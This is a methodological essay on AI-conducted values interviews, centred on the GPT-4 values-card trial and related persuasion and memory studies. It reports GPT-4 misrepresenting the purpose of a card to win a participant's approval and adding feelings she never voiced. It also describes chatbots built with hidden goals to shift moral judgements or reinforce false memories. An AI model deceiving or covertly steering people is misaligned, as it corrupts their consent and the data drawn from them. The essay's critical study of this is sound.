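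According to *Check List for Values Cards*, a guide to writing the cards, the writer should make sure that the person isn't living this way to meet other people's expectations or because of a clear goal or fear, such as making money or being accepted. The guide also excludes norms that the person has merely absorbed. If her feelings about the story clash, the story may contain more than one value, and the guide recommends focusing on a single moment.

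These are good tests for a patient interviewer with a cooperative participant. In the published transcript, GPT-4 comes closest to applying them when it asks whether consulting the Bible makes the participant more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She says yes to both. But confidence is a benefit of reading the Bible, so her answer doesn't show whether she would still read it if it made her less confident. The question is also leading, which makes a polite yes more likely.

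### When to stop asking

In the trial, GPT-4 keeps asking questions until it can confidently write a value in the card format. This stopping rule keeps the interview brief, but the model can be confident about a card that leaves out the most important part of what someone thinks. Dana's story about the pancake recipe would be enough for a card about curiosity, even if she also believed that parents must never humiliate a child and was waiting for a chance to say so.

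Geiecke and Jaravel give the participant more say in when the interview ends. Their prompt allows up to about 30 questions and requires the model to ask, before finishing, whether the person would like to discuss anything further. The interview ends when the person says they have covered everything or no longer wants to continue. The model then sends a hidden code, and the chat window closes with a prepared message. The trial could have included a similar final question by adding one message: "Is there anything else that matters to you here that we haven't talked about?"

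Their prompt also has stricter rules about asking questions. The model must keep its questions open and never suggest a possible answer, even a broad theme. This would forbid the question about the wise grandmother, though that question seems worth asking once the participant has explained her rule in her own words. The model must also ask only one question per message, but Geiecke and Jaravel found that current models have trouble doing this consistently. In the published transcript, most of GPT-4's follow-up messages contain two questions.

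There is some evidence that a simple prompt like theirs can produce a competent interview. Sociologists read 20 of the AI interviews, two readers to each, and judged them comparable to what they imagined an average human expert could have done in a text chat. Separately, sociologists graded AI interviews alongside real ones by trained colleagues, and gave the AI interviews nearly as high grades. The topics included career choices, housing and voting, so the grades show that a model can draw people out, but not that it can tell a value from a means to an end.

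### Other ways to run the interview

Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Interviewer, works from a list of questions. Researchers tell the company's model Claude the study's purpose and what they expect to find in each group, and Claude drafts the list for them to edit. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the list but adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Because Claude asks everyone about the same topics, researchers can compare their answers. Interviews in the GPT-4 trial shared only an opening question and a card format, so two people who picked the same scenario might have discussed quite different things.

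An interview plan could give every participant a chance to mention something nobody should ever do, which the card format tends to leave out. But the researchers would then decide in advance what is worth asking, and their expectations may influence how Claude words the questions.

The plan can also be used in other languages. Anthropic has since used the tool to interview people in 70 languages, each person in their own. Language is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023, but the values card may not suit every culture. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well their process works in countries such as Nigeria and China.

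Generative active task elicitation, a design from 2023, has the model choose questions that will reduce its uncertainty about what the person wants. After hearing "talk to the local religious leader", the interviewer would consider several explanations for that answer and look for a question that would distinguish between them. It might ask about the wise grandmother straight away, while an interviewer following the four strategies might never ask about her. This makes good use of a participant's 15 minutes if the model has thought of the true explanation, but if it hasn't, it could quickly become certain of a false one.

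In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) replace the interview with a role-playing game. They reason that people often can't put their values into words until a conflict forces them to choose. A researcher runs the game. The players act as themselves in a realistic setting, make decisions and justify them to one another. The team records each decision in a table, along with the features of the situation and whatever influenced the player inside or outside the game. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a moral profile of each player from the tables.

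The researchers then gave the players a questionnaire with new dilemmas from the same domain, and compared their answers with those the model gave based on the profiles. In the GPT-4 trial, people said whether a card expressed what they cared about, but nobody used the card to predict what they would say about a new situation. Researchers could add this kind of test to a chatbot interview by saving one scenario for the end.

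Players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions in a game, and those who have to justify themselves in front of others may choose what looks good. Each session also needs a human to run it and take notes, so the game would be hard to offer to thousands of people. De Ninno and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept for software designers who want to understand their users, a more modest aim than collecting a nation's values.

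### What each participant costs

The trial's 500 participants used an average of 35,000 tokens each and took a median of 15 minutes, including the time they spent judging other people's values. That comes to about 17.5 million tokens and 125 hours in total. The hours are approximate because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest people took.

Someone who types a few hundred words uses 35,000 tokens, probably because the program sends the model its instructions and the entire conversation so far each time the participant replies. Geiecke and Jaravel describe their own platform as working this way. If the instructions take up 1,500 tokens and each exchange adds 150, the model processes 23,250 tokens over ten exchanges: 10 × 1,500 tokens of instructions and 150 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) tokens of conversation. The conversation itself is only 1,500 tokens long. Drafting the card and writing stories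 about other people's values would add to the total.

Participants' time is likely to cost more than the model. If a provider charged $10 per million tokens and participants earned $12 an hour, the trial would have cost $175 for the model and $1,500 for the participants. At those prices, researchers can easily afford a longer prompt or a second model to check the first one's questions, but a second model can make participants wait. Geiecke and Jaravel mention an interviewer built from several models that typically took six seconds to reply, while their own single model responds almost at once.

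Covering more scenarios would cost much more because each one needs its own participants. If the 500 people had been split evenly, each scenario would have had about 167. At that rate, 300 scenarios would need 50,000 people and 12,500 hours. Their pay alone would be $150,000, 50% more than the OpenAI grant.

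## Drafting the value and letting the participant accept, edit or reject it

Once the interviewer has asked enough questions, GPT-4 condenses the conversation into a card of about 50 words. Only the participant checks the draft against what she meant, so the method relies heavily on her approval. The one conversation the researchers published in full shows why her approval is weaker evidence than it first appears.

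### From a conversation to a card

In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues used one prompt to find out what a participant pays attention to and another to write this up as a card. Researchers could therefore rerun the writing prompt on an old conversation without interviewing the participant again, though Klingefjord and colleagues don't report trying this. If five runs produced cards that differed only in wording, the conversation probably contained enough to identify the value. If one card was about wise mentors and another about obedience, the draft the participant saw would depend partly on chance.

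A separate writing prompt can't fix a poor interview, though. GPT-4 summarizes most of the participant's answers before asking the next question, and if a summary is slightly off, the next question is based on that summary rather than on what the participant said.

The participant sees the draft in the chat window, where GPT-4 asks whether it reflects what she values and what she would change. Some participants see another person's card instead, because the software substitutes that card when it judges the two to be the same. She can keep asking for edits until she is satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues don't describe a separate option for someone who thinks the whole draft is wrong and doesn't want to fix it, though she can keep objecting or leave.

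### Ten messages about abortion

The published conversation is better read as a stress test than as a typical interview. A language model rated participants' opening answers for ideology, and this participant's scored highest of all the answers about abortion.

The participant begins by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She writes that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder. GPT-4 replies with a fair summary, that the participant seems to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and then asks for a personal story.

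She instead argues that God said "Thou shalt not kill", that people in ancient times knew how to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the law. GPT-4 thanks her for her perspective as a Christian and remarks that her faith strongly influences her decisions. From this reply on, its summaries no longer mention the sacredness of life, and the interview is about faith as a source of guidance, although so far she has written mainly about killing.

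GPT-4 next asks about a difficult decision in which her faith guided her, and she describes one in which it didn't. She once thought she was pregnant, and although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. GPT-4 tells her that she was torn between her situation and her faith, which she hadn't said. She seems closer to saying that her faith should have troubled her more than it did.

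She does not object to this and says that she has since matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice. GPT-4 suggests that she values maturing and reflecting, and asks what she attends to when she reflects. Her fifth message is the most useful for a values card. In it, she says that she thinks about how others would feel and not just about herself, that she remembers how scared and worried she was, and that she did not fully consider the outcome of her actions. In her sixth message, she says the Bible tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. In her seventh, she agrees that consulting it makes her more confident and more aligned with her values.

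GPT-4 then shows her the "Religious Adherence" card, which has four lines under its summary.

| Line on the card | Closest thing she had said |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | The Bible guides Christians in just about any circumstance |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | Nothing; the feelings she named were fear and worry |
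| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She once failed to consider the full outcome of her actions |

GPT-4 added the feelings of loyalty and blessing itself. They may be accurate, since many devout people would recognise both, and the method is partly meant to put half-formed thoughts into words. But anyone who reads the card later will assume that the feelings came from her. The card also omits her concern for how other people feel, even though she named it when asked what she pays attention to. The last line changes her meaning, from regret at not thinking through what would happen to the consequences of disobeying one's religion.

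### A condition that never reached the card

The card also covers every religion, while she had spoken only of Christianity. She notices this at once, replying "Yes exactly" but adding the condition that the user must be a Christian. She explains that her Bible teaches that other ways to God are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own.

GPT-4 had just asked what changes she would suggest, and her reply suggested one. GPT-4 could have made the change by adding "if the user is a Christian" to the card. Instead, it told her that the card was specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. It said ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of a user of another religion.

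The reassurance was wrong about the study, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to build one fine-tuned model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures. Any card that entered the moral graph could, in principle, influence how that model replied to other users. The reassurance also didn't address her objection, because she had already said she couldn't accept a chatbot that supports each user's own religion. She answered no and repeated that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god.

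GPT-4 then narrows the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT and asks whether the card reflects her values there. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she writes. GPT-4 thanks her for submitting her value and the conversation ends, with no revised card in the transcript.

There is a reasonable case for keeping her condition out of a shared model, since most of the public would object to a chatbot that encouraged Christians in their faith but refused to do the same for Muslims. But the researchers should make this decision openly, under a published rule, and then record that she did not agree to the card without the condition. Instead, GPT-4 got her to accept the card by giving her a false account of what it was for. It may well have improvised this account, in which case the researchers could easily fix the problem by putting a short, true statement of how the cards will be used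 into the prompt and telling the model to add nothing to it.

### What the endorsement figures count

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a values card. It was not obvious in advance that the interview would produce a card for people who start with a slogan. The 97% is a completion rate, so it doesn't measure how many people liked their first draft, how many asked for changes, or how often GPT-4 made those changes.

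The better-known figure is that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. After the whole process, a survey asked them, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. The question combines a participant's own card with the cards she voted for, so somebody who was lukewarm about her own card but admired another person's could honestly answer 4. If all 500 people responded, about 55 did not agree, and their conversations would probably be the most instructive ones to read. (A nearly identical figure, 89%, answers a different question: whether people thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the finished graph.)

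Endorsement also didn't vary with how ideological participants were. The researchers used the language model's 1-to-5 ratings of the opening answers to sort participants into three groups: not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological. The very ideological group felt as well represented as everybody else, though they might have been expected to resent the interview as an attempt to convert them. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did, so there is little sign that conservatives felt pressured by the chatbot.

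Still, the same result would appear if the cards were too general for anyone to dislike. Also, because nearly nine in ten participants chose one of the top two answers, the groups had little room to differ.

The Institute makes the stronger claim that people think the cards represent what they care about better than their own earlier answers did. This would be important, because the method is supposed to find the values behind people's slogans. But the survey question that Klingefjord and colleagues published doesn't ask participants to compare the cards with their earlier answers. The Institute concedes in a footnote that some rules have no value behind them, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person.

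### Why someone might accept a card that doesn't fit

Politeness is one possible reason. GPT-4 thanks the woman in the published conversation six times, and it is awkward to tell such a courteous interviewer that it has misunderstood you. Many participants were also in a generous mood. One wrote afterwards that they were honored to take part, and another was happy to help improve ChatGPT. People who feel this way may accept a card even if a line on it seems odd.

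Yet politeness can't be the full explanation. The woman objected clearly and more than once, but GPT-4 failed to act on it. Other participants evidently didn't approve everything they were shown either. In the test of whether values carry over between scenarios, they picked a card only about 38% of the times they saw one, although it is easier to pass over a stranger's card in a list than to reject one that a chatbot has just written for you.

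Fatigue may matter more. The woman had typed seven answers before she saw a draft, and the stories about other people's values were still to come. Objecting to a draft meant more discussion before she could move on. Researchers could use data they already have to check whether people who had been typing for longer asked for fewer edits. If so, some of them were probably accepting drafts in order to finish.

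Participants may also approve a card because it is agreeable and vague. People tend to believe that a general, flattering description fits them personally, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. It helps explain the appeal of horoscopes. "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs", for example, would suit almost any believer. The values card format is meant to prevent this by requiring specific things to look for, but GPT-4 can fill it in with vague ones.

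The most troubling explanation comes from experiments on choice blindness. In the classic version, an experimenter shows someone two photographs and asks which face is more attractive. The experimenter then secretly hands over the photograph the person didn't choose and asks why they chose it. Many people don't notice the switch and defend a choice they never made.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a similar experiment with the kind of judgement developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of written responses and explained their preferences in writing. On some trials, the researchers presented the response a participant had rejected as though she had chosen it. They told all the participants about the switch afterwards.

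A values card might be even easier to get wrong, because the participant didn't write it and has no earlier choice to compare it with. But someone's convictions about abortion are probably firmer than a preference she formed a minute ago between two paragraphs. The woman in the transcript is an example of both, since she defended her view of other religions against a persistent chatbot but accepted feelings of loyalty and blessing without comment.

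### A month of chat and a blind comparison

To interpret a participant's acceptance of a drafted value, researchers need to know how often people would accept a different draft. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) makes this comparison in a small study of 20 people. Participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend, over an average of 24 days and sent about 159 messages each. Day's instructions did not mention values, so the conversations covered topics such as work, lunch and boyfriends. Participants also completed a 57-question survey that scores people on 19 basic values. In a long interview at the end, they looked at what a language model had concluded about them.

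In one part of the interview, the model answered five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, in the participant's place. Participants had written three of the questions. The model produced four answers to each question, and participants rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the model had produced them. These are the average ratings for the questions that participants wrote.

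| What the model based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats with Day | 4.83 |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.62 |
| Values picked at random | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.27 |

The random answers are the most informative for interpreting the endorsement figures in the GPT-4 trial. They had nothing to do with the participant, yet they scored slightly above 3.5, the middle of the scale. Some people said they had given these answers middling scores because they were nice, or general enough to fit any kind of value. An answer can therefore score fairly well just by being pleasant and general. The evidence that the model had learned something about the participants is that answers based on their chats scored 1.13 points higher than the random ones.

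Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one showing their own survey scores and the other showing the scores the model predicted from their chats. Fifteen of the 20 thought their survey chart represented them better. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one realised that she had misread some of the survey questions. Another, who is Korean, thought that people from her country tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. People's descriptions of themselves can also be wrong, so disagreement with them doesn't always mean that the model has made a mistake.

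The model's predictions came within one point of people's own answers on a six-point scale 63.6% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would land within a point of each other 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs), and more often if both favoured the same part of the scale.

One participant's case shows how an explanation can produce agreement. He had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable 5 out of 6. The model predicted a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats, and it wrote on his behalf that he didn't really think about it. When he read this, he decided it was true. He may have been right the second time, but the model had treated his silence as indifference, and a fluent sentence was enough to make him doubt an answer he had given on his own. GPT-4 also gives an explanation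 when it presents a values card, adding a paragraph on how the card captures what the participant has shared.

Yun and colleagues say they studied only perceived alignment, which is whether people think the model has understood them, and not whether it actually has. They recruited a small number of participants, with an average age of 23, through their personal and professional networks. Their use of decoys can be applied to values cards, but the ratings don't carry over because inferring values from small talk is a different task from asking about them directly.

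### Comparing the model's summary with a human reader's

The Meaning Alignment Institute points out that an outside group could also audit how the chat was turned into a card. Reading the conversation would not settle what the participant meant, but an auditor would probably notice that she never mentioned blessing.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), gives some idea of what such an audit might find. Van der Veek used 20 conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged people to reflect on their values in decisions about public safety. He and a second researcher read each conversation and agreed on which values it contained, how important each value was to the person, and what it meant in that conversation. Three language models, all small enough to run on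 a home computer, then did the same task.

The models were good at spotting which values were present, such as privacy or fairness, and agreed with the human readers at a kappa of at least 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). They were worse at ranking the values by importance, where kappa was at most 0.57. When they summarised what a value meant to the person, only 38% to 46% of their summaries were nearly equivalent to the human one, although around 70% were at least roughly similar.

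Naming a value is like writing the title of a values card, and summarising its meaning is closer to writing the list underneath. Klingefjord has said that the list is the part that matters, so the three models were better at the less important task. Larger models may well do better. Two people would also summarise the same conversation somewhat differently, so it is hard to judge how bad 46% is.

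Van der Veek also found that the models' summaries resembled one another more than they resembled the human ones, with between 57% and 71% of pairs nearly equivalent. If researchers use a second model to check the first one's cards, the two models could therefore agree and both be wrong about the participant.

### Tests that a polite yes would not pass

The easiest improvement is for the program to put a quotation from the participant's messages beside each line of the card, and mark any line for which it can't find one. It would have marked "Feelings of loyalty and blessing" as having no supporting quotation, and she could have decided whether to keep it. Yun and colleagues similarly recommend showing the pieces of conversation behind an inference, along with reasons against it and how uncertain the model is. Quotations don't show what the card leaves out, so the program should also list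 the things she said that the card doesn't use.

Decoys would test whether people recognise their own cards. Suppose Dana, the school bus driver, sees her card, "Room for curiosity", mixed with four that other people produced from the homework scenario, and has to choose the one that best describes what she cares about. Someone who guesses will choose their own card one time in five. If 60% of participants choose their own, the simplest estimate is that 50% recognised it and another 10% guessed correctly, which is a fifth of the remaining half. A result like that would change how the 89.1% should be interpreted.

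Dana might pick out her card because she remembers the wording, or because it mentions something from her story. To get around this, researchers could have GPT-4 write a harder decoy from the same conversation with one important line changed, for instance by dropping her request about finishing what one starts. If she can't tell the two versions apart, or doesn't mind which one she gets, that line adds little to the description of her value. Choosing a decoy doesn't always mean her own card is wrong, because Moral Graph Elicitation assumes that people will sometimes find another person's value wiser than their own. Researchers therefore need to ask which card describes her now, not which one she admires most.

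Decoys also let researchers ask again later. After two weeks, Dana will have forgotten most of the wording, and she will no longer be tired or feel that she owes the chatbot an answer. If she still picks her card, it probably describes something lasting. If she doesn't, the card may have been wrong from the start, or her views may have changed. A second interview without the card would help separate these explanations. Some people won't come back, and those who do will likely be the ones who enjoyed the first interview, so researchers should report how many returned.

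Asking people why they accept a card is a useful but weaker check. Choice blindness experiments show that people can give sincere reasons for things they never chose, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that the card fits. The question works better if it is specific and comes before GPT-4's own explanation of the card. For example, "Which line fits you least, and why?" makes it easier for a polite person to criticise. The chatbot could also ask participants for a new example of a time they acted on the value, which someone who accepted the card only to finish the interview will find difficult.

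The participant could also judge the replies a chatbot generates from her card. The Meaning Alignment Institute warned that people who endorse a card might not endorse a model trained on it, and planned to generate replies from the cards and ask people whether the replies expressed their values as they meant them. If the woman in the transcript had seen the "Religious Adherence" card used to generate a warm reply to a Muslim girl who was considering an abortion, she would have known what she was agreeing to, regardless of what GPT-4 told her about personal interactions.

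None of this needs to cost much. At $12 an hour, one extra minute from each of 500 participants comes to $100.

Researchers can record rejections with almost no extra work, since the conversations already contain them. A useful report would give how many people accepted the first draft, how many asked for a change, how many got the change they asked for, and how many left without a card. It would also separate "yes" from "yes, but", so the woman's last message would count as a conditional acceptance, and her condition would stay attached to the card for other participants to read.

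## Testing whether the interviewer shapes the answers

Dana accepted a card about making room for curiosity, but she may have picked up the idea during the interview. An *interviewer effect* is a change in what a participant says that comes from the interviewer's wording, model or manner. Human interviewers cause such changes too, but in a study with fifty interviewers, their different habits partly cancel out. In the GPT-4 trial, the same model conducted all 500 interviews, so any bias towards certain values would have been in the same direction each time.

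### Uncovered, formed or supplied

The interviewer may have uncovered a value Dana already held, helped her form one, or supplied one. In the first case, she had cared about curiosity for years without putting it into words. In the second, she had only a fond memory of a pancake recipe, and the questions made her work out why it mattered. In the third, the recipe was just a trick for getting through fractions until the chatbot admired how she had nurtured her son's curiosity, and she liked the sound of that.

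The transcript could look much the same in each case, with a rule, some questions, a story and a card. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know what Dana thought beforehand and what she would have told a different interviewer.

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. People would say this whether the chatbot had found words for something they already believed, they had just worked out what they believed, or the chatbot had replaced their unclear thoughts with a clear statement of its own. Republicans reported more clarity than Democrats, but the chatbot may have either understood them better or changed their views more.

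### Chatbots that advise and persuade

The most similar experiments used chatbots that gave advice or tried to persuade people. They show that a chatbot can change people's moral and political judgements, but a neutral interviewer might have a much smaller effect.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each person read a short exchange in which an advisor recommended for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some people saw an argument for the recommendation, and others saw no argument. These are the results for people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT.

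| | Advised to sacrifice one: thought pushing was right | Advised against: thought pushing was right |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Advice alone | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no statistically detectable difference, and the results were similar when the researchers attributed the advice to "a moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT.

The experiment was very different from an interview, because people read a transcript instead of chatting, and the text told them what to think about a situation hardly anyone has faced. Every group received advice, so the experiment can't show how much either recommendation changed people's initial views. But it suggests that an interviewer could influence someone by letting an opinion slip, even without arguing for it.

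The experiment also gives a reason to distrust reports of clearer thinking. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people adopted the answer first and then persuaded themselves that it was well reasoned.

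*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, studied deliberate persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, about as long as those in the GPT-4 trial. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8.

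When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded. An alignment target built from the first answers would keep the 12.9-point shift long after most participants had lost it.

The AI persuaders seem to have gained their advantage by supplying a lot of information. They wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one group of AI persuaders to replies of human length and speed, they made only about 12 claims and their effect dropped by 4.2 points. This is fairly reassuring about interviews, because a good interviewer makes very few claims. Still, the restricted AI moved people by almost 10 points, as much as debaters who had spent hours training against the AI that beat them.

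### A persuader that asks questions

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) behaved more like an interviewer. Its instructions described it as an empathetic coach "with neutral position". It was instructed to restate people's reasons, present new considerations through questions, and end each turn with a question. It was also given the hidden goal of shifting the person's moral judgement.

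Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one event, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants spent five minutes talking with a chatbot, four times about the event and four times about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. In the chats about the event, the chatbot tried to make people more lenient if they had rated it above 5 and stricter if they had rated it below 5. If they had rated it exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Participants rated each event again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated all eight again about two weeks later.

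| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The design makes the lasting effect hard to judge, because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time (regression to the mean). Any such drift doesn't show up in the small-talk row, because high ratings coming down cancel out low ratings going up.

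Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the small-talk events by their starting rating. The small-talk ratings barely moved straight after the chat, so the immediate effect looks real. By the two-week follow-up, the high small-talk ratings had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had pushed down stayed about where they were. The researchers take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two groups had narrowed, so the evidence for a lasting change is weaker than for an immediate one.

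Unlike a neutral interviewer, this chatbot had a hidden goal. The control conversation was about cats, so the study can't show how a neutral conversation about the teacher and the ruler would have affected people's ratings. Thinking aloud about the case for five minutes might change someone's rating even if the chatbot didn't push them. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that researchers can't rely on people to report that an interviewer has steered them.

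### How an interviewer can steer without giving advice

An interviewer's question can contain an assumption. If the chatbot asks Dana, "How did you protect your son's curiosity?", she has to accept that she was protecting it or correct the assumption.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how misleading questions affect memory. Two hundred people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera near the place where the robbers got out of their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers counted how many of the five false details people remembered as true.

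| Who asked the misleading questions | False memories straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| An online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| A chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| A chatbot that agreed with the answers and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form and the scripted chatbot asked the same questions, and the difference in their false-memory rates could easily be due to chance. Misleading questions on a form were enough to double the rate of false memories. The rate was about ten percentage points higher with a chatbot that also agreed and elaborated than with the scripted chatbot. Unlike Dana's values, a robbery has facts to check answers against, and the agreeable chatbot was instructed to reinforce errors. But the design is useful because it separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the chatbot's reactions to the answers.

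Chatbots can react warmly even when nobody has instructed them to mislead. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice chatbot with deliberately simple instructions interview 15 university students about their use of AI. They classified all 428 of the chatbot's turns. In 27% of them, the chatbot only acknowledged what the student had said, and its acknowledgements often praised the answer. It asked for an example or more detail in just 4.9%. The study was small and used a 2025 model, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models. But if a chatbot praises Dana's pancake story and merely notes her remark about finishing what one starts, she will learn to talk about the story instead of the remark.

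A chatbot that agrees with every answer can turn a person's first guess into a settled view, even though agreeing may seem fairer. Someone who is told that her tentative answer is insightful has less reason to revise it.

Paraphrases can also make an answer sound better than what the person said. Suppose Dana types, "He was happier when he was cooking," and the chatbot replies that she seems to value her son's autonomy as a learner. She didn't say that, but it is flattering and close enough that she might not correct it. GPT-4 did something similar in the published abortion interview when it told the participant that she had been torn.

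Removing paraphrases altogether would have a drawback, because the students interviewed by Zhang and colleagues took a paraphrase of what they had said as the sign that the chatbot was listening. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) quotes people's own words in its follow-up questions, which is a good compromise. A question such as "You said he was happier when he was cooking. What made you notice that?" shows that the interviewer is paying attention without adding anything to what the person said.

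The model's moral vocabulary is harder to control. Of the 60 trial conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, 22% led to a card called "Informed Autonomy". That is about 13 people, and few of them probably used the phrase. GPT-4 may have found a good name for something they shared, or it may have translated several different concerns into the language of medical ethics, which would make the participants seem to agree more than they did. GPT-4 also wrote the stories people used to compare values, so the same bias could affect those comparisons too.

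### A test with two interviewers

Researchers could estimate the interviewer's influence by running the procedure with two interviewers and comparing the values that come out.

Before the chat, participants would spend a few minutes writing down what the chatbot in the scenario should consider and why that matters to them. The researchers would then randomly assign 250 participants to each interviewer. The interviewers could be two models with the same instructions or one model with two sets of instructions. If both the model and the instructions differed, the researchers couldn't tell which had changed the answers.

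There are precedents for varying both the interviewer and the prompt. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned 40 people to an AI interviewer or a trained human. *LLMREI* (2025) tested an AI interviewer for software projects with a long prompt and a short one. The long prompt generally led to fewer common interviewing mistakes, partly because it included an instruction to give a summary.

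A third model should draft all the cards, using only the participants' messages, so that differences in writing style don't affect the comparison. People who don't know which interviewer a card came from would then decide which cards express the same value.

Two weeks later, everyone would do a second interview, half with the same interviewer and half with the other one. The researchers should use models they can store themselves, because a provider can withdraw a model during a study. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* had to switch from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V4 between two groups of participants because R1 was no longer available through the provider's service.

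The three kinds of value should then leave different patterns.

| The interviewer... | In the written baseline? | As common under both interviewers? | Comes back with the other interviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered the value | Often, in rough form | Yes | Usually |
| Helped form it | Rarely | Roughly, if both helped equally well | Usually |
| Supplied it | Rarely | No | Less often |

The patterns will be less clear than this. If both models tend to suggest the same values, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, a value the interviewer supplied will look like one the participant formed. A third group who write about the scenario alone for 15 minutes would help detect this. A supplied value can also last, as the false memories did, and reappear with any interviewer.

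Writing the baseline could itself change the cards, because someone who has just written "take the computer away" may feel she has to defend it. Asking only a random half of the participants to write a baseline would test this.

### How large a difference counts

Suppose a card about autonomy appears in 22% of the 250 interviews under one model and 32% of the 250 under the other. That is 55 people against 80, or 27% of all 500. If the interviewer made no difference, the gap between the two groups would still vary by chance, with a standard error of

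√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points.

The observed 10-point gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. This would be notable for a single value chosen in advance, since chance produces a gap at least that large only about 1.2% of the time.

But Klingefjord and colleagues ended up with 85 distinct values. If researchers test all 85, chance alone should produce about one gap of this size (85 × 0.012 ≈ 1), and they would naturally notice it. The usual remedy, which *AInterviewer* also used, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Here, 5% becomes 0.05 / 85, or about 0.06% for each value. A gap then has to reach roughly 3.4 standard errors, or about 14 points in this example instead of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the researchers would need about 720 people per interviewer.

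Most values would be far rarer than this one. Five hundred people spread over 85 values is about six per value, so even a strong interviewer effect on a typical value could go undetected. Finding no significant differences would therefore be weak evidence that the interviewers were neutral.

It would be better to start with a single test of all 85 values together. The test adds up the differences between interviewers, shuffles the interviewer labels thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. If that is rare, the interviewer affects the answers, even if it isn't yet clear for which values.

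The second interview also allows a single comparison, between people who return to the same interviewer and people who switch. Suppose 60% of the 250 people who return produce the same value as before, but only 45% of the 250 who switch do. The 15-point difference is about 3.4 standard errors, well above the roughly 2 required for one test. It would mean that switching interviewers changed the value for about 15 people in every hundred, beyond the 40 whose value would have changed anyway.

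### When forming a value is the point

The test uses what Dana wrote before the interview as a reference point. A constructivist, who thinks people build their values partly by reflecting and talking, would ask why her first answer deserves that status. She may have got "take the computer away" from her own father or a radio host. If GPT-4 helped her think beyond that answer, the method worked as intended.

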